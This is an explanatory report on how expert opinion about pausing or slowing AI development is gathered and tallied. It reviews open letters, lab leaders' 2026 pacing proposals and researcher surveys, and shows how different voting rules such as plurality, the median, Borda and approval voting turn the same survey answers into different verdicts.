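# Aggregating expert opinion on whether to pause or continue AI development

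## What it means to ask experts whether AI development should pause

Expert aggregation combines many specialists' opinions into a single answer. Governments, journalists and campaigners want such an answer on whether AI development should pause. A pause here means a deliberate halt or slowdown in building more capable AI systems. Nobody has held a binding vote of experts on this question, so anyone who reports that "experts" favour or oppose a pause is inferring it from surveys of researchers, signatures on open letters, or forecasts of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

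Turning expert opinions into a verdict requires choices, and different choices can produce opposite verdicts from the same opinions. Social choice theory, the study of how groups decide, deals with such choices. The public calls that people cite most often are a useful place to start because their requests differ a good deal.

### What the public calls asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The request was narrow, since other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue, as the Future of Life Institute's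 *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained nine days later. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" also needed interpreting, and the institute suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of power.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement contains no call for a pause, and a person can sign it and go on running an AI lab, as Altman and Hassabis did. Anyone who cites it in favour of a pause is therefore adding a premise of their own.

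The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories included Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The prohibition has no fixed length and would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be done safely and controllably and strong public support. The first condition is itself an expert verdict, but the statement doesn't specify which scientists count or how many of them make a broad consensus.

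"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, contains a much weaker request. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wanted these tools to be available in case the world needs to slow down. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

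Some people who signed the letter seem to want something close to a pause. The blogger thezvi collected signers' comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought there should be a plan for one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was glad to see "consensus across labs", and the signers did widely agree on the value of preparing. But we can't tell from the 1,224 signatures thezvi reports how the signers would divide if they had to choose between slowing down now and carrying on.

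### The slowdown calls of autumn 2026

By September several heads of labs were asking for more than preparation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading lab, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also wrote that the pause proposals of 2023 made little sense at the time, because the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). So a poll that defined a pause broadly enough to include slowing down would presumably have counted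 Amodei as an opponent in 2023 and a supporter in 2026.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed the essay within nine hours, though Hassabis said that the details "need working through". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody had defined slowing down, which could mean an extra week of safety tests or six months between model generations. On 30 November, Amodei set out a more specific plan, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. Regulators could block dangerous training runs, and a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei still regarded stopping altogether as neither feasible nor desirable.

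Other people took positions well outside this range. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that the world needs an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports.

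David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, also questioned the lab leaders' motives. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The reasoning, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, is that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb and a small company with many custom models cannot. Sacks had already proposed a test of the labs' sincerity in a September post, which takes up much of Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like, and that if they don't, the public will know what the campaign was about.

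The test does little to separate sincere executives from cynical ones, because both can be expected to refuse to slow down first. A chief executive may sincerely want every lab to slow down but refuse to do so alone because rivals would take the lead. Anthropic has slowed down slightly on its own, though, by delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Still, Sacks is right that these speakers have a commercial stake in the rules they propose. Opponents of regulation are also not the only ones who doubt their sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the AI companies, complained that technology firms have a long history of announcing one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken state proposals for mandatory audits.

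### Preferences, judgments and probabilities

These statements are hard to add up partly because they are of different kinds. Krueger expressed a preference for a moratorium over continuing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a yes-or-no judgment about the state of the field, that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes this judgment as part of a consensus forming in the industry. The word "responsibly" brings in a value, but the claim is mainly factual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a probability of more than 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade.

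Preferences, judgments and probabilities each call for a different method. A group can combine preferences by voting. It can combine judgments by counting who accepts and who rejects each statement, but when several statements are logically connected, the majority's answers may contradict one another. The study of that problem is called judgment aggregation. A group can combine probabilities by averaging them, and there is more than one kind of average.

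Experts' risk estimates don't show whether they favor a pause unless we also know each expert's pause threshold, the level of risk above which that expert, given their values, prefers pausing to continuing. Suppose three experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 40%, and would accept risks of at most 0.5%, 15% and 50%, respectively, for the sake of AI's benefits. The first expert, who gives the lowest risk estimate, wants to pause and the other two want to continue, even though the average estimate of 17% sounds like a strong case for pausing.

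Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of the AI labs, skips this step in a well-known kind of argument. In comments that thezvi reprints, Soares writes that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization, and that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He is right about the bridge, but that is because nearly everyone's threshold for closing one is far below 2%, since people can cross the river another way. A person who believes, with Amodei, that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years has some reason to set a higher threshold for AI. A 2% risk may still be far too high, but the forecasts alone can't show that.

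Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. If he is right, a bare probability such as "10%" is also an incomplete answer. One expert may mean the risk if the race continues as it is, while another may have already allowed for regulation they expect. To decide about a pause, one would want each expert to estimate the risk both with a pause and without one.

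A poll that records only whether people favor slowing down also leaves out their reasons. Bessent and Zuckerberg would both be counted as opposed, but Bessent's stated reason would no longer apply if China agreed to a pause that others could verify, whereas Zuckerberg's still would.

### Who is asked, what they are asked, and how the answers are combined

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines proposals to build AI that acts on the aggregate ethical views of society. Baum objects that society has many possible aggregate views, depending on three choices that somebody must make: standing (whose views are included), measurement (how their views are identified) and aggregation (how those views are combined). He adds that the same choices arise in every social choice, with or without AI. For a tally of expert opinion on a pause, the choices are which experts to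 ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers.

"Pacing the Frontier" gave standing to employees of frontier AI companies, which excludes Krueger and most academics. It measured opinion by willingness to sign one fixed text, and aggregated it by counting the names. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute instead let anyone sign its letter online, and people maliciously added names that did not belong there. The institute also conceded that not all of the real signatories fully agreed with the letter. It had consulted only a few experts on the draft, and the rest first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign.

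Signatures record only agreement. Researchers who found the text too strong, found it too weak, or never heard of it are all missing from the list.

Baum argues that experts cannot settle these matters entirely among themselves, because the process cannot set its own starting point. Women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, before a vote on who counts as an AI expert, someone has to decide who can vote.

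Baum also separates two reasons for consulting many people. The first, a procedural one, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This is a poor reason for asking only experts, since whether AI development pauses affects everybody. The second is that a crowd may reach better results than an individual. This is the natural reason for turning to experts, but it needs a standard of "better" from outside the crowd. A forecast can be judged by whether the event happens, although nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true. A preference for pausing has no comparable standard until someone has said which outcomes are good. It would therefore be a mistake to give experts' preferences the authority that their forecasts might earn.

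In this report, the electorate is the set of people whose answers are counted, even if nobody has called the process an election. A voting rule is a procedure that turns everyone's answers or rankings into a collective choice; simple majority is the most familiar one. The verdict is the choice the rule produces: pause, slow down, continue or speed up. (Where a ballot lists pausing and slowing down separately, "pause" means only a halt.) The default is what happens if the group reaches no decision.

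The default is easy to overlook but can strongly affect the outcome. Suppose 55 of 100 experts want a slowdown and 45 want to continue. Under simple majority, the verdict is to slow down. If a slowdown needs two-thirds, there is no decision, and development continues because that is the current default. Roughly the same has happened in practice. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and no real enforcement. The signatories of the superintelligence statement want to reverse this default. Under their proposal, if 55 of 100 scientists thought that superintelligence could be built safely and 45 did not, that would hardly be a broad consensus, and the prohibition would stay in place.

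## What AI researchers have been asked, and what they answered

Since 2023, several teams have surveyed AI researchers about the pace of development. Unlike lists of signatures, surveys also count people who disagree or have no strong view. But each team asked something different, so a writer can present researchers as keen to speed up, wary of speed or firmly against stopping, depending on which survey the writer cites.

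### Faster or slower

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They ran the survey in October 2023, about six months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, and offered participants $50 or an equal donation to charity. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

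One question was what rate of "global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". The instructions were to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". Only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% preferred the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". (Because of rounding, the figures add up to 101.)

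Altogether, 39% preferred faster progress and 35% slower progress, so neither side had a majority, and the gap may be noise. To keep the questionnaire short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to only a random part of the sample, and several questions got about 650 answers. If the pace question is one of those, a four-point difference is well within sampling error. The percentages also exclude 29 people who answered "other".

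Respondents who wanted all development to stop had no matching option and had to choose "much slower" or "other". The 5% who chose "much slower" are therefore not a measure of how many researchers favour a pause. The 35% who wanted slower development come closer to supporting a pause in the broad sense, but they did not endorse any way of bringing one about.

The assumption about all projects also removes Bessent's objection about China. A researcher who shares that objection could still choose "somewhat slower", because the question assumes that China slows down too. But the same researcher might vote against every real proposal to slow down. Similarly, someone who wants faster progress only to keep their own country ahead has no reason to choose "faster" if every rival speeds up equally.

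*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a blunter survey from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from people with recent AI papers on a preprint server, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They analysed 4,260 answers, from about 4.3% of those invited. Their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire.

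When asked how far they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible", four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). About three in ten took neither side.

The same set of opinions could produce both the 2023 result, in which more researchers wanted to speed up than to slow down, and the 2024 result, in which more rejected maximum speed than embraced it. In a hypothetical group of 101 researchers matching the 2023 percentages, all 16 who want much faster progress might agree with the UCL statement, along with 13 of the 23 who want somewhat faster progress. All 35 who want slower progress might disagree, along with 5 of the 27 who like the current speed. Then 29 would agree, 40 would disagree and 32 would take neither side, which is almost exactly the UCL result. This split is invented, and the two samples differ.

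Rejecting "as quickly as possible" is a weak commitment, since a person who does so may want just one more month of safety tests for each new model. Only 9% of the UCL respondents thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, so at least three-quarters of those who rejected maximum speed did not hold that view.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, is inevitable. About half of the respondents thought it was. They were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). The respondents who named those worries may well not be the ones who wanted speed. Still, it will often be wrong to assume that a researcher who believes in powerful AI wants to slow its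 development.

### Stopping AGI research

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about something more drastic in a survey of its community. Its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) combined the survey with the work of 24 experienced researchers. Of the 475 survey respondents, about a fifth were students, two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, and just over half were in North America.

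The most widely reported figure is that 70% of respondents oppose halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place, as TechSpot put it. This appears to be the clearest expert opinion on a pause in any of the surveys.

The 70% figure may be less clear than it appears. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), the majority "either doesn't support a halt or believes one would be unenforceable". If that description is accurate, the 70% combines people who think a halt would be bad with people who think it would be good but unenforceable. Separating the two groups could change whether most respondents appear to favor a halt. Suppose that 30 of 100 respondents want a halt, 40 do not, and another 30 would want one if it could be enforced. Then 70% do not support a halt, but 60% would support one that everyone obeyed.

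The 70% also represents fewer people than the total of 475 suggests, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered those on AI reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI questions drew a share in this range, the 70% amounts to between 100 and 185 people. AAAI warns about bias from this self-selection in the embodied AI results, and the same warning applies to the AGI results.

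Other answers make it hard to interpret the 70% as support for developing AGI as fast as possible. In the same survey, 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Among those who answered the ethics and safety questions, 61% favoured regulation to make AI safer. And 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People who believe this have less reason to want a halt, but opposition based on this belief could weaken quickly if the belief turned out to be wrong.

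In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by Cybernews, a technology news site, nearly 40% favoured slowing down the most advanced systems. The poll is useful mainly because it is recent. Even if Cybernews had drawn its sample at random from the whole field, the margin of error would be more than nine points on either side, so the true share could be as low as 30% or close to half. Comparing this result with the 35% of 2023 doesn't show whether opinion has changed, because slowing the most advanced systems is a narrower proposal than slowing all AI progress, and a person can easily favour the first and oppose the second.

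### How one researcher can give conflicting answers

A researcher might want the whole world to slow down somewhat, doubt that governments could arrange it, and think AGI is decades away. She would choose "somewhat slower" in the survey by Grace and colleagues and disagree with the UCL statement. She would oppose AAAI's proposed halt to AGI research as unenforceable and premature, but she might well support Cybernews's proposal to slow the most advanced systems. Her answers to three of the surveys would put her on the side of caution, while her answer to the AAAI survey would put her among the 70% against a halt, even though her views were the same throughout.

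The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold views of this kind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, at the World Economic Forum in 2026, both favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. They would support slowing down if a survey let them assume that everyone complies, but if they had to judge compliance themselves, their answers would depend on how pessimistic they felt about diplomacy when asked.

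The length of the proposed slowdown also matters. The 2023 question about pace covered five years. A halt "until" full safety mechanisms exist has no end date, so a researcher who doubts that anyone will ever fully control an AGI system will read it as a permanent ban. That researcher could reject the halt and still support a six-month pause. The UCL statement specifies no period, so respondents had to supply their own.

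A halt of this kind would also make stopping the default instead of continuing, as the superintelligence statement would. Researchers who are unsure whether control is possible may accept a default of continuing but object to a default of stopping, because both responses preserve the status quo. Rejecting "as quickly as possible" doesn't commit a researcher to any change, because development may already be slower than the maximum.

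The wording of a question could probably sway many researchers toward either faster or slower AI development. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 40.9% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Such people may answer a question about speed differently depending on whether it brings the benefits or the risks to mind.

Grace and colleagues tested how wording affects forecasts by asking random groups of respondents the same question in different forms. The question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call high-level machine intelligence. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. According to the first group's answers, the chance would reach 50% in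 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the answers should have been similar, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. The occupation question came after several others about particular jobs, and it lacked an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so this comparison is less well controlled than the other one.

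These effects were on forecasts, and preferences about pace may be less sensitive to how a question is asked than guesses about dates. Some wording changes also made no difference to the results, such as when Grace and colleagues added an example about bias to a question on AI safety research. Even so, if the form of a question can double a forecast, a lead of four points is too small to support a verdict.

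### The dispute over framing

Some critics think the 2023 survey has a deeper problem than unstable wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI and one of the 24 researchers on its panel, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks asking such questions promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, almost regardless of the answers.

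O'Donovan and colleagues make the related complaint that Grace and colleagues treated researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, then asked them for the probability of human extinction. They say this approach "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers" and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the survey is part of a series run by an organisation focused on existential risk.

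O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question in their own survey: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into about 50 categories. The largest was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. They see this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives in the media and in policy.

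The 3% figure is often quoted on its own and is easy to misread. It is the share of researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk, not the share who take that risk seriously. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave AI at least about a 10% chance of leading to human extinction or something comparably bad. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can take existential risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

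The size of the existential risk category also depends on how the coders drew its borders. They put worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), and humans losing agency or meaning (1.0%) in separate categories. Together with existential risk, these come to as much as 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers received more than one code, which is about the size of the largest category. Whether these worries belong together is debatable, but the choice determines whether they appear as a fringe concern or a leading one. More relevant to the question of a pause, few respondents gave pace itself as their main worry. Only 1.6% of answers expressed a worry about the speed of development, and 1.0% a worry that progress might stall or pause.

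Grace and colleagues answer much of the criticism. They agree with the UCL team that AI researchers are not expert forecasters, and write that the predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". They asked about extinction in three different ways to see how much the wording mattered, and the share of respondents who gave it more than a 10% chance ranged from 41% to 51%. They tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. They also kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about the future of AI. Only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample doesn't appear to be made up of activists.

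Grace and colleagues also recorded many answers that weigh against alarm. When they asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They also plot hundreds of individual answers, from the extremely hopeful to the extremely gloomy, and stress how widely respondents disagree.

These replies don't answer Dietterich's objection about the assumption. Anyone who doubts that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist should give a much lower probability of disaster overall than of disaster assuming that it exists. Varying the wording of the extinction questions doesn't resolve this problem. It doesn't answer his broader complaint either, because every version raises the prospect of extinction.

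But neither objection much weakens the result on pace. The pace question mentions neither extinction nor high-level machine intelligence. If the rest of the questionnaire made respondents fearful, as the critics suggest, they would presumably lean towards slower progress. If many researchers stayed away because, like Dietterich, they disliked the survey's preoccupation with catastrophe, those absentees would presumably lean towards continuing. Both biases would inflate the 35% who wanted to slow down. So the critics' case, if it holds, makes the 2023 result worse for supporters of a pause and gives them no reason to dismiss it as biased against them.

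The UCL questions, like any survey's, also reflect a point of view. O'Donovan and colleagues began the project with an interest in making AI research more democratic, and they conclude that researchers and policymakers should work on present risks "rather than speculating on future potential risks". An open question about the one greatest worry suits that conclusion, because respondents who name an everyday problem can't also name a long-term danger. The question is legitimate, but it doesn't show whether the people who answered "misinformation" would support a pause because of a different risk.

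### What has happened since

The three larger surveys are old by the field's standards. Grace and colleagues collected their answers in October 2023 and O'Donovan and colleagues in the summer of 2024, while AAAI published its results in March 2025. All three predate the advances of 2026, most of those of 2025, and the lab leaders' calls for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026. Only the Cybernews poll came after those calls began.

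The survey's age affects the pace question because "current speed" meant the speed of 2023. If progress has accelerated since then, a researcher who chose that option and still prefers the same speed would now have to choose "slower". The 27% of respondents who chose "current speed" could therefore create a majority for slowing down without changing their minds. Some of the 39% who wanted faster progress may also now have the speed they wanted.

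Researchers' views sometimes change quickly. Grace and colleagues had run a very similar survey in the summer of 2022, when respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In the later survey, that date was 2047. It had moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022. The 2022 survey did not include the pace question, so we can't tell whether views on speed changed too.

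For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Twenty-five interviews can't replace a survey of thousands, Krueger himself wants an indefinite moratorium, and researchers who name a risk don't necessarily want to stop. But the interviews suggest that researchers in 2025 had a specific development in mind, more or less the one that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to be able to slow down a year later. None of the 2023 and 2024 questions about pace was specifically about that development.

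*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a new survey of experts in the United States and China on what the risks are and which methods of addressing them are most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, with views converging as the risks become more apparent. Contradictory answers do seem likely, but a survey could test how much of the disagreement is real. It could describe one specific slowdown, including its length and who must comply, and ask each respondent whether they would support it, first assuming that every country and company obeys and then without that assumption. The AAAI figure may have counted people who would say yes only to the first question as opponents of a halt.

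## How the voting rule changes the verdict

Even if someone ran this survey and every expert understood the question the same way, the verdict could depend on the voting rule. With two options, there is a strong argument for simple majority. With more than two, sensible rules can produce different verdicts, as the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues illustrates.

### Two options

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes them.

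Universal domain means that the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes. Anonymity means that the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote, so a famous professor's vote counts as much as a doctoral student's. Neutrality means that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. Positive responsiveness means that if "pause" and "continue" are tied and one person moves from "continue" to "pause", then "pause" wins. If "pause" was already winning, the move can't make it lose.

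An example with six experts, three on each side, shows why these conditions lead to majority rule. Suppose a rule makes "pause" the winner. If all six experts switch sides, neutrality requires "continue" to win. But each option still has three votes, and anonymity means it doesn't matter who cast them, so "pause" must win again. To avoid this contradiction, the rule must call the vote a tie. By positive responsiveness, if one expert then switches sides, the tie breaks in favor of the side that gained a vote, and further switches in the same direction can't undo the result. So whichever side has more votes wins. Similar reasoning works for any number of voters.

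Neutrality is the condition that people on either side of the pause debate are most likely to reject. It rules out requiring a larger majority to pause than to continue, or the reverse. Yet many fair procedures are not neutral. A jury, for example, may need a supermajority to convict because the law presumes innocence. Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe may think those who want to continue should bear the burden of proof. Someone who thinks governments need a very good reason to stop research will want to put that burden on those who want to pause. May's theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes neutrality.

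Goodin and List (2006), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, accept that some of the conditions may need relaxing when there is good reason to treat voters or options differently. They give the examples of some expert panels, where voters are treated differently, and some referendums with a bias towards the status quo, where options are. An expert vote on pausing AI could well do both.

### Five options and three verdicts

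If 101 researchers again matched the survey's percentages on the question about pace, 5 would choose "much slower", 30 "somewhat slower", 27 "current speed", 23 "somewhat faster" and 16 "much faster".

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first choices wins. That is "somewhat slower", with 30, so the verdict is to slow down.

Another way to count the answers is to group them by direction. Then 39 researchers (23 + 16) want faster progress and 35 (5 + 30) want slower progress, so the verdict is to speed up.

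A third way is to line the researchers up from the slowest preference to the fastest and take the answer of the middle person, number 51. The running total is 5 after "much slower", 35 after "somewhat slower" and 62 after "current speed". Number 51 therefore chose "current speed", and the verdict is to continue as before.

All three counts use the same answers, and none of the methods is unusual. News reports often group answers, for instance. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* did so and found "an undecided picture" on a pause, with about 35% on each side. It also reported that the "much faster" group was three times the size of the "much slower" group.

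A weakness of grouping is that it ignores the 27 researchers who like the current speed. If they had to pick a direction and 16 of them picked slower, slower progress would win by 51 to 50.

May's theorem supports simple majority rule for two options, but someone must first decide which two to offer. If the question is whether progress should be slower, the answer is no, by 66 to 35. If the question is whether it should be faster, the answer is also no, by 62 to 39. But if the question is whether the speed should change at all, the answer is yes, by 74 to 27, so no speed satisfies all three majorities.

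The three verdicts also differ in how much chance could have affected them. The lead of faster over slower and the plurality winner's lead may both be noise. AI Impacts' results page for the survey, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), lists 675 responses to this question, or 646 without those who chose "other". The published percentages match 193 people for "somewhat slower" and 174 for "current speed", a lead of only 19. Chance is much less likely to have changed the median, which would move only if more than half of the respondents wanted slower progress or more than half wanted faster progress, and neither group reached 40%.

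### Plurality or the median?

Goodin and List found an argument for plurality rule, which has a poor reputation among voting theorists. They extended May's four conditions to any number of options and proved that, if each person casts a single vote, plurality is the only rule that meets them all. The pace question collected one answer from each person, so anyone who accepts May's conditions here seems committed to the plurality winner, "somewhat slower".

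The median avoids this conclusion because it violates neutrality. If the researchers who chose "much slower" and those who chose "current speed" swapped answers, neutrality would require the winner to change from "current speed" to "much slower". But 27% would now choose "much slower" and 57% would choose either that or "somewhat slower", so the median would be "somewhat slower".

This seems a good reason to give up neutrality in this case, rather than the median. Neutrality among many options makes sense for candidates in an election, who come in no particular order, but speeds are ordered, and a neutral rule ignores that information. Knowing the order lets us infer from a vote for "much faster" that the voter probably prefers "current speed" to "somewhat slower".

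The economist Duncan Black made this idea precise in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a libertarian favours a lower tax rate than a socialist does, but each likes a rate less the further it is above or below their favourite. Black proved that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes.

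"Somewhat slower" is the plurality winner among the 101 researchers, but it would lose a direct vote against "current speed" by 66 to 35. The 27 whose favourite is "current speed" would vote for it, and so would the 39 who want faster progress, because it is closer to their favourite than "somewhat slower" is. "Current speed" would also beat "somewhat faster" by 62 to 39, with the votes of the 27 and of the 35 who want slower progress. The two extreme options would do no better against "current speed".

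All of this assumes that preferences are single-peaked. The survey collected only first choices, not rankings, and first choices alone are compatible with almost any outcome. If everyone who did not choose "much slower" ranked it second, it would be the Condorcet winner despite having only 5 first choices. It would beat "somewhat slower" by 71 to 30 and the other options by more. Hardly anyone would believe that respondents hold these preferences, but we can rule them out only by assumption, because the survey answers are consistent with them.

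The assumption that preferences are single-peaked is plausible for most researchers. But a researcher might think that only a drastic slowdown would give safety research enough time, and that a mild one would delay AI's benefits for nothing. This researcher would rank "much slower" first, "current speed" second and "somewhat slower" last of the three, which is not single-peaked. Such rankings would add to the votes for "current speed" over "somewhat slower".

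"Somewhat slower" would beat "current speed" only if at least 16 of the 39 researchers who want faster progress preferred slowing down to staying at the current speed, and "somewhat faster" would beat it only if at least 12 of the 35 who want slower progress preferred speeding up. So "current speed" still wins even if quite a few researchers have unusual rankings. With enough such rankings, there may be no Condorcet winner, a problem the next section discusses.

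### What Borda and approval voting would need

In *Voting Procedures*, Brams and Fishburn describe a voting procedure as the responses a ballot allows and the way of tallying them. Two well-known procedures need ballots that Grace and colleagues did not use.

In the Borda count, each voter ranks all the options. With five options, a voter's first choice gets 5 points, the second 4, and so on down to 1 for the last. The option with the most points wins. Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended this method in 18th-century France, argued that people who can name only one candidate cannot express their opinions fully enough.

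In approval voting, each voter marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. Voters have to decide how good an option must be to count as acceptable, but they don't have to rank the options. A survey on the pace of AI development would have to ask which speeds respondents could accept as well as which they liked best.

Here is an invented set of rankings for the 101 researchers. The first choices match the survey, and all the rankings are single-peaked.

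| Researchers | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | much slower | somewhat slower | current speed | somewhat faster | much faster |
| 30 | somewhat slower | much slower | current speed | somewhat faster | much faster |
| 27 | current speed | somewhat faster | somewhat slower | much faster | much slower |
| 23 | somewhat faster | current speed | much faster | somewhat slower | much slower |
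| 16 | much faster | somewhat faster | current speed | somewhat slower | much slower |

"Current speed" wins the Borda count with (5 × 3) + (30 × 3) + (27 × 5) + (23 × 4) + (16 × 3) = 380 points, ahead of "somewhat faster" with 357 and "somewhat slower" with 329.

Now suppose each researcher approves of their top two speeds. "Somewhat faster" gets 27 + 23 + 16 = 66 approvals and wins, while "current speed" gets 50 and "somewhat slower" gets 35. Approval voting therefore gives a different winner from the Borda count, the median and plurality rule, even though 62 of the 101 researchers prefer the current speed to "somewhat faster".

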